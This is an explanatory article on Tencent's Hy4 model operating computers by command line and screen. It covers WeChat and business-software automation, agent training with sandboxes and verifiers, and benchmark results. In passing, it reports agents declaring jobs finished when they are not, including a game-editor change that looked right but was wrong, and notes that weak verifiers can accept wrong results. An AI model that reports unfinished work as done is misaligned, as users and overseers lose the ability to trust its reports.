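# Hy4's computer use and the automation of WeChat and business software

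## Hy4, WeChat and what it means for a model to operate a computer

Hy4 is a large language model from Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns WeChat. The final version came out on 4 November 2026. According to Tencent's launch announcement, Hy4 is the first Hy model that can take in images and the first that can operate a computer, by typing commands and by using the windows and buttons on the screen.

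Models from other companies could operate a computer before Hy4, so Hy4 is interesting mostly because of Tencent's other products. Much of China chats, pays and shops on WeChat, and millions of companies use a workplace version of it. Other programs can use much of the software in and around these two apps only through the screen. Commentators infer that a Tencent model able to operate a screen could automate that software, from ordering in a shop's WeChat app to taking a purchase through a company's approval process. Hy4's ability to click a button is not enough to establish this.

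### The model and its releases

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Hy4's language part has 770 billion parameters but uses only about 49 billion of them, or about 6 percent, to process any one token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. According to Tencent's model card for the preview version, which had the same totals, 77 of the model's 78 layers each contain 256 small sub-networks, the "experts", and every token passes through eight of these plus one more that always runs. This reduces computation, but a server still has to hold all 770 billion parameters in memory.

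The context window, about one million tokens, also matters for long jobs. It is the amount of material the model can take into account at once, including the instruction, any documents, and the record of what it has done so far. That record grows quickly. A reporter for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) tried the model before its release, and a single 3D-modelling job used half a million tokens (*腾讯Hy4开眼了*, 2026).

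Tencent (2026) released a preview of Hy4 on 28 August with known faults, including checking its own work more than necessary. In *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it accepted only text and was much larger than July's Hy3, which had 295 billion parameters and about a quarter of Hy4's context. The final version, released on 4 November, had more training, as well as vision and computer use. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 with vision and computer-use capabilities* (2026) reports that it was available through outside platforms such as OpenRouter and in Tencent's own products, including WorkBuddy, a desktop agent for office work, and CodeBuddy, its counterpart for programmers. Tencent acknowledged at launch that a large gap remained between Hy4 and the best closed models.

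Tencent launched Hy4 flash, a smaller and cheaper model, on 16 November. It has 224 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash* (2026) puts its cost per task at one-twentieth of the full model's, a figure from Tencent's internal benchmark.

At the launch on 4 November, Tencent promised to publish Hy4's weights, the parameters that let anyone run the model on their own machines, "in the coming days". It released them on 20 November under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026) reports that Tencent posted the weights on four public code and model sites, together with a system card describing its safety tests. Hy4 flash had come out two days earlier under Tencent's own licence, according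 to 凤凰网's *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源* (2026).

Open weights could matter a good deal for business software, because an agent that works through screenshots captures whatever is on the screen, such as salaries, prices and customers' names. A company that runs Hy4 itself does not have to send any of that to Tencent, but it needs far more hardware than an ordinary office PC. Willison put the preview download at 1.56 terabytes, roughly two bytes per parameter, and Tencent's instructions for running it spread a compressed copy over eight processors.

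The announcement presents computer use as new in the final version, both through typed commands and through the graphical interface. The use of typed commands is probably less new than that suggests, since the preview already worked inside CodeBuddy and its model card advertises long programming jobs, which coding agents do largely by running commands. But the preview could not take images as input, which a model needs to see a screen.

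### Renaming 200 files

To illustrate the basic terms, suppose somebody has a folder of 200 photos, named IMG_0001.jpg to IMG_0200.jpg, and wants to replace "IMG" with "Beijing" in every name.

Most people would do it in the graphical interface, or GUI: the windows, buttons and menus that a person sees and clicks. They select a file, choose Rename, type the new name, press Enter and go on to the next. At four actions a file that makes 800 for the folder. (Windows and macOS can also rename a whole selection at once, which helps as long as the pattern is one that the menu offers.)

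The command line is a text window in which typed commands run programs and scripts directly. On a Mac or a Linux machine, one line deals with the whole folder:

`for f in IMG_*.jpg; do mv "$f" "Beijing_${f#IMG_}"; done`

The line finds every file whose name starts with "IMG_" and changes that prefix to "Beijing_". It finishes almost at once, but a mistake in it spoils 200 names just as quickly, whereas a slip of the mouse usually spoils one.

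Now suppose the photos are in an online storage service instead. The service may have an API (application programming interface), a documented interface through which one program can call another without using its screen. A short script can then send 200 rename requests, one for each photo, and get back a confirmation or an error for each. But the owner of the service issues the access keys and chooses which operations the API offers. A service might let people rename files on its web page but not through its API.

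An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The model itself only produces text, so a program around it runs the command the model has written, or moves the pointer to the position the model has given, and then returns the output or a new screenshot. The model uses that to produce the next step, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or something stops it. To rename the photos, an agent might list the folder, write the line above, run it, and list the folder again to check that all 200 names have changed.

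In computer use, a model operates ordinary software through mouse and keyboard actions on the screen, typed commands, or both. Some writers use the term only for on-screen actions, but Tencent's announcement also applies it to typed commands.

An agent has no reason to click for a job this simple. If each photo should instead be named after the building it shows, the model has to look at the image, because a filename like "IMG_0117" doesn't identify the building. And if the pictures exist only inside a program that has neither commands nor an API, the agent has to click, just as a person would.

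Desktop WeChat is a fair example of such a program. The Zhidongxi reporter asked Hy4, running in WorkBuddy, to catch up on a WeChat group and summarise the messages about work. Working entirely through the screen, Hy4 opened WeChat, found the group, scrolled through it and noted the contents in about two minutes. The summary was fairly complete and included edits to an article that someone had posted as a picture. The reporter had to leave the computer alone while Hy4 was operating it, because other activity could stop the run. This is one person's trial on one machine, but it gives a good idea of what "operates a computer" means in practice.

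### WeChat, mini-programs and WeCom

Tencent launched WeChat in 2011. It has since grown beyond messaging to include social networking, games, shopping and everyday services, according to Meridian Play's *China WeChat Mini Games Industry Report 2026*. Weixin, the edition for mainland China, and WeChat, the international edition, together had 1,449 million monthly active accounts at the end of September 2026, 2 percent more than a year earlier, according to Tencent's third-quarter results (腾讯控股, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公佈*, 2026). One person can have several accounts, but the total is still larger than the number of mobile internet users in China, which the research firm QuestMobile put at 1.281 billion for the same month.

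A mini-program is a small app that runs inside WeChat without separate installation. A restaurant can use one to take orders, or a clinic to book appointments. Customers open a mini-program by tapping a link or scanning a code. The larger ones have more users than most ordinary apps. *九年榜首，腾讯靠的早已不只是微信* (奇点湃, 2026) cites QuestMobile's figure of 156 million monthly users for a single mini-program that shows short dramas. Tencent counts more than 500 million monthly users in 2025 and 500,000 developers for mini-games, one kind of mini-program, according to PocketGamer.biz's *WeChat Mini Games crosses 500m monthly active users*.

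WeChat also has its own AI assistant, Xiaowei, which Tencent is still gradually rolling out. In November, Tencent's head of public relations, Zhang Jun, said Xiaowei had 30 million daily users, the first user figure published for it, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). Xiaowei is a product inside WeChat, while Hy4 is a model, and it is easy to attribute one's abilities to the other.

WeCom, also known as Enterprise WeChat, is Tencent's workplace version of WeChat. Staff use it to talk to one another and to customers, who can keep using ordinary WeChat. According to headlines on DoNews' *企业微信* topic page, WeCom had more than 14 million connected companies in August 2025 and 180 million active users in January 2022. The user count is nearly five years old, so it indicates little more than the current order of magnitude.

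WorkBuddy connects these products with Hy4, which users can select as its model. The launch announcement describes a connection to WeCom that brings in chats, emails, documents, calendars and meetings, which sounds like a data connection that involves no clicking. Tencent reported in its results that WorkBuddy has more than ten million users a day, who together consume over 100 trillion tokens a day. That is roughly ten million tokens per user, far more than anybody types or reads. Most of it probably comes from agents rereading the growing record of a task at each step.

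### Approval systems, ERP and the missing API

In an approval system, an employee fills in a form for leave, an expense or a purchase, and the system sends it to a manager and then perhaps to the finance department. Each can approve it, reject it or send it back, and the system records who did what and when.

ERP stands for enterprise resource planning, the software in which a company records its orders, stock, purchases and accounts. Information constantly has to move between the two kinds of system. An approved purchase, for example, has to appear in the ERP as an order, and if nobody has connected the systems, a clerk reads it off one screen and types it into another. People mean this kind of work when they talk about agents for business software.

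If both systems had an API, a short script could do the copying without a model that can read the screen. Often, though, there is no API that an outsider can call. Somebody has to write an API, document it, decide who may call which function, and keep it working when the underlying program changes. A vendor whose customers all use the program on screen has little reason to pay for that. Companies also modify their ERP over the years to suit their own procedures, and the vendor's standard API, if there is one, may not cover the modified parts. It is hard to say how common each of these situations is.

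In other cases an interface exists but is of no use to outsiders. When somebody clicks Save in a web-based ERP, the page sends a request to the server, so a channel for programs already exists. But the vendor has usually documented it only for its own developers, can change it overnight, and may forbid customers to build on it. Other owners charge for access. DoNews carried a report in May 2022 that WeCom planned to charge service providers for licences to call its interfaces, and that the charge would extend to apps companies had built in-house.

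A company that controls its software can give agents direct access to it, as Tencent has done internally. IT168's *腾讯WorkBuddy覆盖50%中国企业500强，完成90亿次任务请求* (2026) describes how Tencent connected more than 300 interfaces of its internal ERP, across nine areas of business, to WorkBuddy. Employees can ask for operating figures or start an approval by typing a sentence. Every call runs under that employee's own identity and permissions and leaves an audit record. The model doesn't have to find buttons on a screen, but the connection has to be built by engineers with internal access to the ERP. A firm that bought its stock system fifteen years ago from a vendor that has since closed has no such engineers to turn to.

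## How one model uses the command line and the screen together

In hybrid action, a model chooses at each step between a screen action and a command, script or API call. It needs both because renaming a folder of photos takes hundreds of actions by clicking alone, and an agent limited to typing commands cannot read a chat in desktop WeChat. Tencent said at launch that Hy4 combines the two flexibly, according to DoNews. Tencent has published little about how Hy4 chooses between them. Other developers have described comparable models in much more detail, and Tencent has done the same for a smaller model called UI-Mate.

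### One round after another

Suppose the manager of a few shops wants to combine last year's monthly sales files into one spreadsheet with a chart. The files are on a supplier's website that has no API, so somebody has to download them by clicking.

In each round, the program around the model sends it the instruction, the record of earlier steps and the latest observation. The observation is a screenshot when the agent is working on screen, or the text a command printed, including any error message. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning, for example that January's file is at the top of the list, and then an action, such as a click on the Download button beside it. The program performs the click, waits for the page to stop changing and takes another screenshot, and the next round begins. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) counts each round of reasoning, action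 and observation as one step. UI-TARS-2 is an agent from ByteDance, the company that developed TikTok, and can use both a screen and a terminal.

Once the agent has downloaded all twelve files into one folder, it writes and runs a short script to merge them, then checks the number of rows. It returns to the screen to look at the chart, because the script can run without errors even if the labels overlap. The browser and the command line must be able to reach the same files, so ByteDance gave its sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent practises, a shared file system. Shell commands can process a file there as soon as the browser has downloaded it.

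The model checks its work mostly by reading the next observation and comparing it with what the last action was supposed to achieve. It then goes on, repeats the action or tries something else. A hands-on review on 凤凰网 describes Hy4 checking things it has built in this way, taking screenshots of the result and revising it.

A screen can look right even when the agent has made the wrong change. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) gives an example from a game editor, where the agent had to set which bullet a character fires. It picked the right bullet file but attached it to one copy of the character in one level instead of changing the template for all copies. The two operations look almost the same on screen, and the agent treated the job as done. A command listing which project files had changed would probably have revealed the mistake.

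The loop ends when the model issues an action marking the job as finished or reaches its turn limit, which was 200 in Tencent's office tests of UI-Mate. In the model card for UI-Mate-9B, the nine-billion-parameter version, Tencent warns users not to take a reported success as proof that the job was done.

Long jobs also fill much of the model's context window, because each screenshot uses many tokens. Tencent allows 1,800 tokens per screenshot in its long UI-Mate runs, so a hundred would exceed the 128,000-token window of the 27-billion-parameter version. The program keeps only the five latest screenshots as images and up to 40 recent steps as text, and has a model summarise anything older. Hy4's window of about a million tokens would hold about 550 screenshots if Hy4 uses a similar number of tokens per image.

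To save time, the model can issue several actions in one turn, such as clicking a field, typing a date, pressing Tab and typing an amount. It gets a new screenshot only after the last action, so if the first click lands in the wrong field, the later actions go wrong too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 3.83 recorded actions per turn in Tencent's office tests. UI-Mate-27B needed about three seconds for a typical step, including two for the model itself. Its median office run took 71 turns, or roughly three and a half minutes at that pace.

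### Actions and grounding

The list of actions that a model may choose from is short. A typical set for a hybrid agent looks like this:

| Kind of action | Examples | What the model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | click, double-click, drag, scroll | a new screenshot |
| Keyboard | type text, press Ctrl+S | a new screenshot |
| Command or script | list a folder, run a Python script | printed text or an error |
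| API or tool call | fill a range of spreadsheet cells | a result or an error |
| Control | wait, ask the user, declare the job finished | a new screenshot, an answer, or nothing further |

UI-Mate-9B has pointer, keyboard and control actions. UI-TARS-2 also has terminal commands and calls to outside tools. Tencent says Hy4 operates both the command line and the screen, so it needs at least pointer, keyboard and command actions.

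Pointer actions depend on grounding, which means finding the screen position of the element that an instruction refers to. To press Save, for example, a model has to turn "Save" into a pair of coordinates. UI-Mate gives positions on a grid of 1,000 units each way. If it outputs 912 across and 64 down on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the program clicks 1,751 pixels from the left edge and 69 from the top. One grid unit is less than two pixels wide, so rounding has little effect. Clicks miss because the model has picked the wrong spot or the program has mishandled the scaling between the screenshot and the display.

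*UI-Mate* also describes a Mac app that tolerates small errors in the click position. Operating systems keep a list of the buttons and fields on the screen so that screen readers can describe them to blind users. The app looks up the element at the chosen position and, if a user can press it, presses it directly. Some software, such as a drawing canvas, does not appear in that list. The app then simulates an ordinary click, which requires accurate coordinates.

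A command needs no grounding because it refers to a file by name, so it still works if someone moves the window or changes the theme.

### Choosing between a command and a click

Commands suit bulk edits. *UltraCUA* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Apple and the University of Hong Kong that can fill any number of spreadsheet cells with one function call. An agent without that function has to find, click and fill the cells on screen. The researchers also packaged a keyboard shortcut as a function, so the agent can change the colour theme in the code editor VS Code without going through the menus.

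Commands are also better for exact values. A script can set a width to 4.35 millimetres directly, while dragging a handle to that width takes luck or patience. (If the program has a box for typing the number, the screen is nearly as good.)

A model can also read a command's text output more easily than a screenshot. In another of Tencent's UI-Mate examples, the agent had to fill in a visa form using PDF documents. It enlarged a document without scrolling to the relevant fields, misread the figures, and submitted a financial certificate that fell short of the $18,000 requirement. The run scored 24.5 percent. A command that extracted the text would have returned the exact digits, provided the PDF contained text rather than scanned images.

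For other jobs, the agent has to use the screen. The program may have no commands or API, as with desktop WeChat, or the job may involve judging appearance, such as whether a chart is legible. Some information also exists only in an open window, such as unsaved edits, the object a user has selected, or an unanswered dialogue box.

Using the command line and the screen on the same document can lose edits. If a script changes a file while a program has it open, the program may overwrite the change at the next save, or the script may work from a version that lacks the user's unsaved edits. A good hybrid agent saves and closes the document first, or makes the change through the open program, but a model with access to both methods won't necessarily do this.

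### Forty clicks or one script

Replacing clicks with commands can help because each click can fail. In a hypothetical job of 40 clicks, where each click succeeds 98 percent of the time and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent.

Now suppose that one script replaces 32 of the clicks and works 95 percent of the time. The script is less reliable than any single click, but the job now has only nine steps that can fail. The chance of finishing the job is 0.95 × 0.98⁸, or about 81 percent.

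Both figures assume that clicks fail independently. In practice, failures tend to cluster, because a model that misreads an icon once will probably misread it every time. For the same average reliability, this clustering makes the chance of getting all 40 clicks right higher than 45 percent. If all 40 clicks succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 98 percent.

The calculation also leaves out checking. Suppose the agent notices some of its failures and tries each failed action once more, with the same chance of success as before. If *p* is the reliability of an action and *d* the share of failures that the agent notices, the reliability becomes *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*. For a 98 percent click and an agent that notices nine failures in ten, that is 99.8 percent. The effect on the whole job is large:

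| Failures the agent notices | 40 clicks | One script and 8 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 81% |
| Half | 66% | 90% |
| Nine in ten | 91% | 97% |

So a careful agent that only clicks can do better than a careless one that also writes scripts. This again assumes that a failed action changes nothing. That is reasonable when a click misses its button, but not when a message goes to the wrong customer.

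Clustering makes retries less useful, because an agent that has misunderstood something usually misunderstands it again. Before its final stage of training, Yang and colleagues' smaller model completed 27.0 percent of the test tasks on a single try. With four tries at each task, it succeeded at least once on 37.9 percent. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the tries independent, that figure would have been 72 percent. A person or program also still has to recognise which of the four tries succeeded.

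### Taking the programmatic actions away

Two research groups have compared the same model with and without programmatic actions. Both used OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop.

The *ComputerRL* project at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Z.AI first had to create functions for programs that lacked convenient ones (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A person supplies example tasks for an application, and a language model identifies the operations the tasks need, writes them as Python functions and tests them. Any function that fails goes back for correction. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o attempt the tasks, once with screen actions alone and once with the functions as well.

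Yang and colleagues gathered hundreds of functions from software manuals, open-source projects and scripts that a coding agent had written while solving earlier tasks. They tested their own seven-billion-parameter model and a stronger system in which OpenAI's o3 made the decisions and a separate model, GTA1-7B, did the grounding.

| Model and tasks | Screen only | Screen and functions |
|---|---|---|
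| GPT-4o, all tasks | 11.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o, office programs | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, professional programs | 14.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o, workflows across programs | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| UltraCUA-7B, all tasks | 25.1% | 27.0% |
| o3 with GTA1-7B, all tasks | 44.0% | 48.2% |

The GPT-4o result looks dramatic and the other two modest. On 369 tasks, 1.9 percentage points is about seven tasks. The gap is hard to explain because the groups wrote different functions and tested different models, but GPT-4o's poor use of the screen is probably part of the reason. It failed almost nine in ten tasks with clicks alone, which left a lot of room for the functions to help.

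The functions helped the model least on workflows across several programs, the tasks most like copying an approved purchase into an ERP system. A function that edits a spreadsheet doesn't help the model carry the right figure into the next program.

Functions also shortened the work. With them, UltraCUA-7B averaged 8.5 steps instead of 9.2, and the o3 system 13.2 instead of 15.5.

The experiments removed the functions and kept the screen, so they do not measure how much the screen contributes. Lai and colleagues also trained a text model and a vision model by the same method, and the two scored 48.1 and 48.9 percent, respectively. The text model presumably received a written description of what was on the screen. This suggests that seeing the picture added very little on these tasks, though it would matter more with software that provides no such description.

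All these scores are from 2025, and newer models have overtaken them. On OSWorld-Verified, an updated version of the test, Lai and colleagues' nine-billion-parameter vision model scored 48.0 percent using a set of functions. By August 2026, UI-Mate-9B, which is the same size and has only mouse and keyboard actions, had reached 66.2 percent, and UI-Mate-27B had reached 77.0. An agent with a keyboard can still open a terminal window and type into it, so the distinction between using the screen and using the command line is not perfectly sharp. In Tencent's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4 percent. A year of better models and training raised scores by more than the functions had for UltraCUA, and GPT-4o's gain is a poor guide to how much Hy4 benefits from having both the command line and the screen.

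More recent work suggests that much of the benefit is now in speed and cost. *CUA-Universe* (Wang, 2026) describes a method from September that turns ordinary desktop programs into practice environments with both a screen and a command line, 16 programs so far. Training on them raised a nine-billion-parameter model's OSWorld success rate by 16.8 points and cut its steps by 57 percent and its tokens by 44 percent. On the project's own test of hybrid tasks, the gain was 39.3 points. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they don't separate the benefit of having commands from the benefit of more practice.

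### Practice tasks, sandboxes and rewards

A model cannot learn to use the command line and the screen together from reading alone. A recorded run is useful for training only if developers can recreate its starting point, carry out its actions and check its result. They therefore need many tasks, machines and checks.

Yang and colleagues produced more than 17,000 practice tasks in two ways. For about 4,000, they started with functions that check whether a task has been completed. Given one function that looks for a file and another that looks at the browser's address, for example, a language model writes a task that would satisfy both, such as finding the Python documentation and downloading its PDF tutorial. For the rest, they let agents wander through applications and had a language model propose a task that suited the screen they had reached. Those tasks are more varied but have no ready-made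 check, so another model has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

The files used in a task matter as much as the instruction. In *UI-Mate*, Tencent's researchers first had a language model generate the documents and spreadsheets for office tasks, but found them short and uniform. Real files were about six times as large, and runs that used them averaged 58 steps instead of 39. The researchers also vary the wallpaper, desktop layout and application settings so that the model doesn't learn to expect a button in one place.

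Each attempt needs a computer that the agent can damage without causing harm elsewhere. ByteDance runs several thousand virtual machines (simulated computers) with Windows, Ubuntu or Android. Tencent's system for UI-Mate covers Ubuntu, Windows and macOS. A program sets up the machine, lets the agent work, scores the result and clears everything away for the next attempt.

The score comes from a small program called a verifier, which inspects the machine at the end and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Good verifiers are hard to write. If the task is to save an invoice as a PDF, a verifier that checks only for a PDF will accept an empty one, while one that requires a particular filename may reject a correct invoice. Tencent requires every UI-Mate verifier to return 0 on the untouched machine and 1 on a finished example. But when a language model audited verifiers that had passed, about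 18 percent did not match their instructions, most often because they were too strict. Tencent's researchers then test each verifier with a plausible wrong result, which it should reject, and a different correct result, which it should accept.

Training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the reasoning and actions of successful runs, turn by turn. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and training makes the choices in its successful runs more likely.

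UI-Mate's method compares several attempts at the same task. If the agent tries eight times and succeeds twice, the average score is 0.25, so each successful run gets a credit of 0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every credit is zero, so the group provides no training signal and the system drops it.

Failed runs tend to be longer, though, because a lost agent keeps trying things, and the credit applies to every turn. If the two successes took 20 turns each and the six failures 60 each, the successes contribute 40 × 0.75 = 30 and the failures 360 × −0.25 = −90. Training would then mostly discourage what the agent did in failed runs, rather than reinforce what it did in successful ones. UI-Mate corrects for this by weighting the average by turns, which gives 40 ÷ 400 = 0.10. Each turn of a success now gets 0.90 and each turn of a failure −0.10, so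 the totals are 36 and −36.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when not to call functions. Yang and colleagues gave a score of 1 for success and −1 for failure, plus a bonus of 0.3 for a success that used a function. Despite the bonus, the model called functions less often overall after training. The number of failed runs with function calls fell from 122 to 66, which suggests that many of the earlier calls had done harm.

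Lai and colleagues started one experiment with a model that scored 15.2 percent on OSWorld. Training it to imitate successful runs raised the score to 31.9 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 42.0 percent. Progress then stalled because the model kept repeating a few approaches and had stopped trying alternatives. The researchers next trained it to imitate a varied selection of its own earlier successes, which left the score about the same but made its behavior less repetitive. A second round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.8 percent.

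ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 by repeating the whole training cycle. After each round, the newest model generated more runs. The good runs became examples for fine-tuning, and the weaker ones went into an earlier, broader stage of training. ByteDance also installed recording software on people's computers and asked them to talk through what they were doing, because ordinary recordings capture clicks but not the reasons for them. In September 2025, UI-TARS-2 scored 47.5 percent on OSWorld. UI-Mate-9B has since beaten it on a test of Windows tasks, scoring 61.7 percent to its 50.6 percent.

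Tencent built UI-Mate-9B by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, and then training it with reinforcement learning. The paper includes a new test of 100 long office tasks across 41 applications, with Slack, Gmail and Google Sheets among the most common. Qwen3.5-9B completed 5 percent of the tasks, UI-Mate-9B 34 percent and GPT-5.6-Sol 71 percent. UI-Mate-9B also earned 67 percent of the available partial credit, so it often completed most of a task. Tencent's researchers found that the larger version failed some tasks by leaving one field blank or not sending the last notification.

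A user can also show UI-Mate a procedure once. Software turns the recording into a list of subtasks, without screen coordinates, and the agent follows the list as far as the live screen allows. On 33 of the office tasks, a demonstration raised the 27-billion-parameter version's success rate from 17 to 35 percent. However, each demonstration showed the same task the agent then attempted, and the researchers have tried only ten cases in which the demonstrated task differed from the agent's.

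### What Tencent has disclosed about Hy4

Tencent says much less about Hy4's own training. According to 凤凰网, Tencent trained the model specifically on Blender, CAD and the game engines Unreal Engine, Unity and Godot. The launch statement also mentions training on long tasks across several applications.

The most specific detail comes from 数智奔流, who reported in a DoNews column eight days after the launch that the Hy team had built a sandbox with Tencent Cloud's Agent Runtime team, installed several hundred applications in it and had the model run through them repeatedly. The launch reports from 凤凰网 and DoNews do not mention the sandbox, and the columnist gives no source for it. The claim is plausible, since every developer discussed here trains in sandboxes and Tencent already had one for UI-Mate. Several hundred applications would be far more than the 16 in *CUA-Universe*. But installing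 applications is easier than creating tasks and verifiers for them, and the column gives no number for either.

None of these accounts explains how Tencent checked success, whether Hy4 learned computer use by reinforcement learning, or what the training rewarded. They also don't explain how Hy4 locates items on the screen (grounding) or how it chooses between a command and a click. None of them compares Hy4 using both the command line and the screen with Hy4 using only one.

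UI-Mate, published under the name of Tencent's Hy Frontier Team ten days before the Hy4 preview, shows that Tencent can build practice tasks, verifiers and sandboxes on a large scale. It does not fill the gaps above, because it describes much smaller models with a different base, not Hy4's training. Its models also act only on the screen, so its recipe does not cover the choice between commands and clicks that Tencent advertises for Hy4.

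For WeChat, the choice of applications in the sandbox matters more than their number. ByteDance found that public training material contained notably little about Chinese-language applications, and a few hundred Western desktop programs would do little to fix that. Tencent could put WeChat, WeCom and their mini-programs into a sandbox more easily than any competitor, but neither the launch reports nor the column indicates that it did.

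## Blender, CAD and other professional software

The programs Tencent has named in connection with Hy4's training, such as Blender and CAD, are professional tools, not WeChat or office systems. DoNews reports that Tencent intended this training, along with practice on long tasks across several applications, to improve how the model plans and carries out specialised work. Blender is a free program for making 3D models and animations. CAD, or computer-aided design, is a category of software that engineers and architects use to draw parts and buildings to exact dimensions.

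The launch reports do not name a CAD program or give a score for this part of the training. The choice of program matters because a script written for AutoCAD will not run in SolidWorks. TechNode reports that Tencent's product teams helped to train and evaluate Hy4 on real workflows, and that game development was one of three areas of focus. Tencent is one of the world's largest games companies, which probably explains why its list also includes three game engines.

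### Small targets, modes and depth

A program like SolidWorks or Blender surrounds its drawing area with toolbars, lists of objects and panels of settings, while a web form might have a dozen labelled fields. Many of the program's buttons are small icons without text, so an agent has to know what an icon means as well as click it accurately.

Extra information about the screen helps agents, but each kind has a drawback. In *ProSoftArena*, Ai, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models in 13 professional programs using several descriptions of the same screen. One method draws a numbered label on every button so the agent can pick a number instead of a position, but in a crowded toolbar the labels cover neighbouring buttons. Another adds the text list of elements that screen readers use, which gives positions but often not the meaning of an icon. With that list, GPT-5's success rate on the simplest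 tasks rose from 28.9 to 45.1 percent.

Many of these programs also have modes that change what a key does. In Blender, the X key deletes the selected object in Object Mode, but in Edit Mode it opens a menu for deleting some of the object's points, edges or faces. The only sign of the current mode may be a word in a small menu at the edge of the view, and an agent that overlooks it can act on the wrong thing even when its plan is sensible.

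Depth also makes selecting objects harder. A click has two coordinates and the scene has three, so the program has to choose a point along the line of sight, usually on the nearest surface. To select a bolt behind a plate, the agent must first turn the view or hide the plate. After it turns the view, every screen position it noted earlier is out of date. This probably explains why, in *ProSoftArena*, giving GPT-5 a record of up to five earlier steps helped a good deal in R, a statistics program where people mostly type code, but only modestly in SolidWorks.

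### A plate with four holes

Most professional programs can also run scripts. Blender has Python built in, and a script can create, move or measure the objects in a scene with or without the window open. The agent can then inspect the result in the viewport, the part of the window that shows the scene, or have Blender render a picture. AutoCAD, SolidWorks and many other CAD programs have an automation interface through which a script can make the same part that a person would draw with the mouse.

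Suppose an agent has to model a plate measuring 100 × 60 × 5 mm, with a 6 mm hole at each corner centred 10 mm from both edges. On screen, it chooses a plane, draws a rectangle, types its two dimensions and gives it a thickness. It then selects the top face, draws four circles, types a diameter and two distances for each, and cuts them through the plate. That could easily take 40 actions, and later ones depend on earlier ones. The circles belong to the face the agent draws them on, so if it selects a side face by mistake, all four holes will go in the wrong direction.

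In FreeCAD, a free CAD program, a short Python script does the same job:

```
import FreeCAD, Part
plate = Part.makeBox(100, 60, 5)
for x, y in [(10, 10), (90, 10), (10, 50), (90, 50)]:
    hole = Part.makeCylinder(3, 5, FreeCAD.Vector(x, y, 0))
    plate = plate.cut(hole)
Part.show(plate)
print(plate.Volume)
```

The second line makes the solid plate. The loop then removes a cylinder of radius 3 mm and height 5 mm at each of four positions. The last two lines display the plate and print its volume, which the agent can compare with its own calculation. The solid plate has a volume of 100 × 60 × 5 = 30,000 mm³. Each hole removes π × 3² × 5, or about 141.4 mm³, so the finished plate should have a volume of about 29,434 mm³.

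The volume check catches some mistakes and misses others. Here are a few, with what the agent would see from above if the plate were 1,000 pixels wide on the screen:

| What the script made | Volume (mm³) | View from above |
|---|---|---|
| The correct plate | 29,434.5 | looks right |
| Holes 12 mm across, because the script used 6 mm as the radius | 27,738.1 | holes clearly too large |
| Holes only 4 mm deep | 29,547.6 | easy to miss |
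| One hole 10 mm out of place | 29,434.5 | 100 pixels off, obvious |
| One hole 0.2 mm out of place | 29,434.5 | 2 pixels off, easy to miss |

A misplaced hole removes as much metal as a correct one, so checking the part's volume won't reveal it. Someone looking at the screen can spot it, but not if it is only 0.2 mm out of place. To catch an error that small, the script has to read back the centre of each hole and compare it with the position in the order.

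Even when a script can read back the centres of the holes, the agent benefits from looking at the part, because the same model writes both the part and the check. If the customer's drawing gives the hole positions from the centre of the plate and the model takes them as distances from a corner, the check will contain the same mistake and pass. Comparing a picture of the result with the customer's drawing gives the model another chance to notice.

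### Thirteen programs by mouse and keyboard

*ProSoftArena* is the broadest test of how well agents use professional software on screen. Its 436 tasks cover Photoshop, Illustrator, Excel, R, the code editor VS Code, the CAD programs AutoCAD and SolidWorks, the engineering simulators ANSYS and Multisim, and four tools for maps, chemistry, microscope images and interviews. It does not cover Blender. The agents worked in a Windows 11 sandbox.

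Each task has its own verifier. For a Photoshop task, it may compare the finished image with the expected one pixel by pixel, and for VS Code it reads the settings file. The supplement to *ProSoftArena* includes the full verifier script for an Illustrator task in which the agent had to draw a triangle. The script saves the drawing as a file of shapes, reads the list of corners and returns 1 if any shape has three.

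The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty and also timed experts on them. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, running as a computer-use agent, had the best overall results:

| Level | Example | Tasks | Expert's average | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | adjust the brightness in Photoshop | 252 | 5 steps, 15 seconds | 45.9% |
| A whole task in one program | draw a badminton court in AutoCAD | 164 | 20 steps, 83 seconds | 24.4% |
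| A task across several programs | total street populations in the map program ArcGIS, then analyse them in Excel | 10 | 87 steps, 8½ minutes | 0% |

No other model completed a task across several programs either. The remaining ten tasks were creative ones, such as designing a logo, and the researchers compared the results with human work instead of scoring them automatically. The agents' designs were often incomplete or shapeless, partly because drawing a curve with the mouse requires a long, precisely controlled drag.

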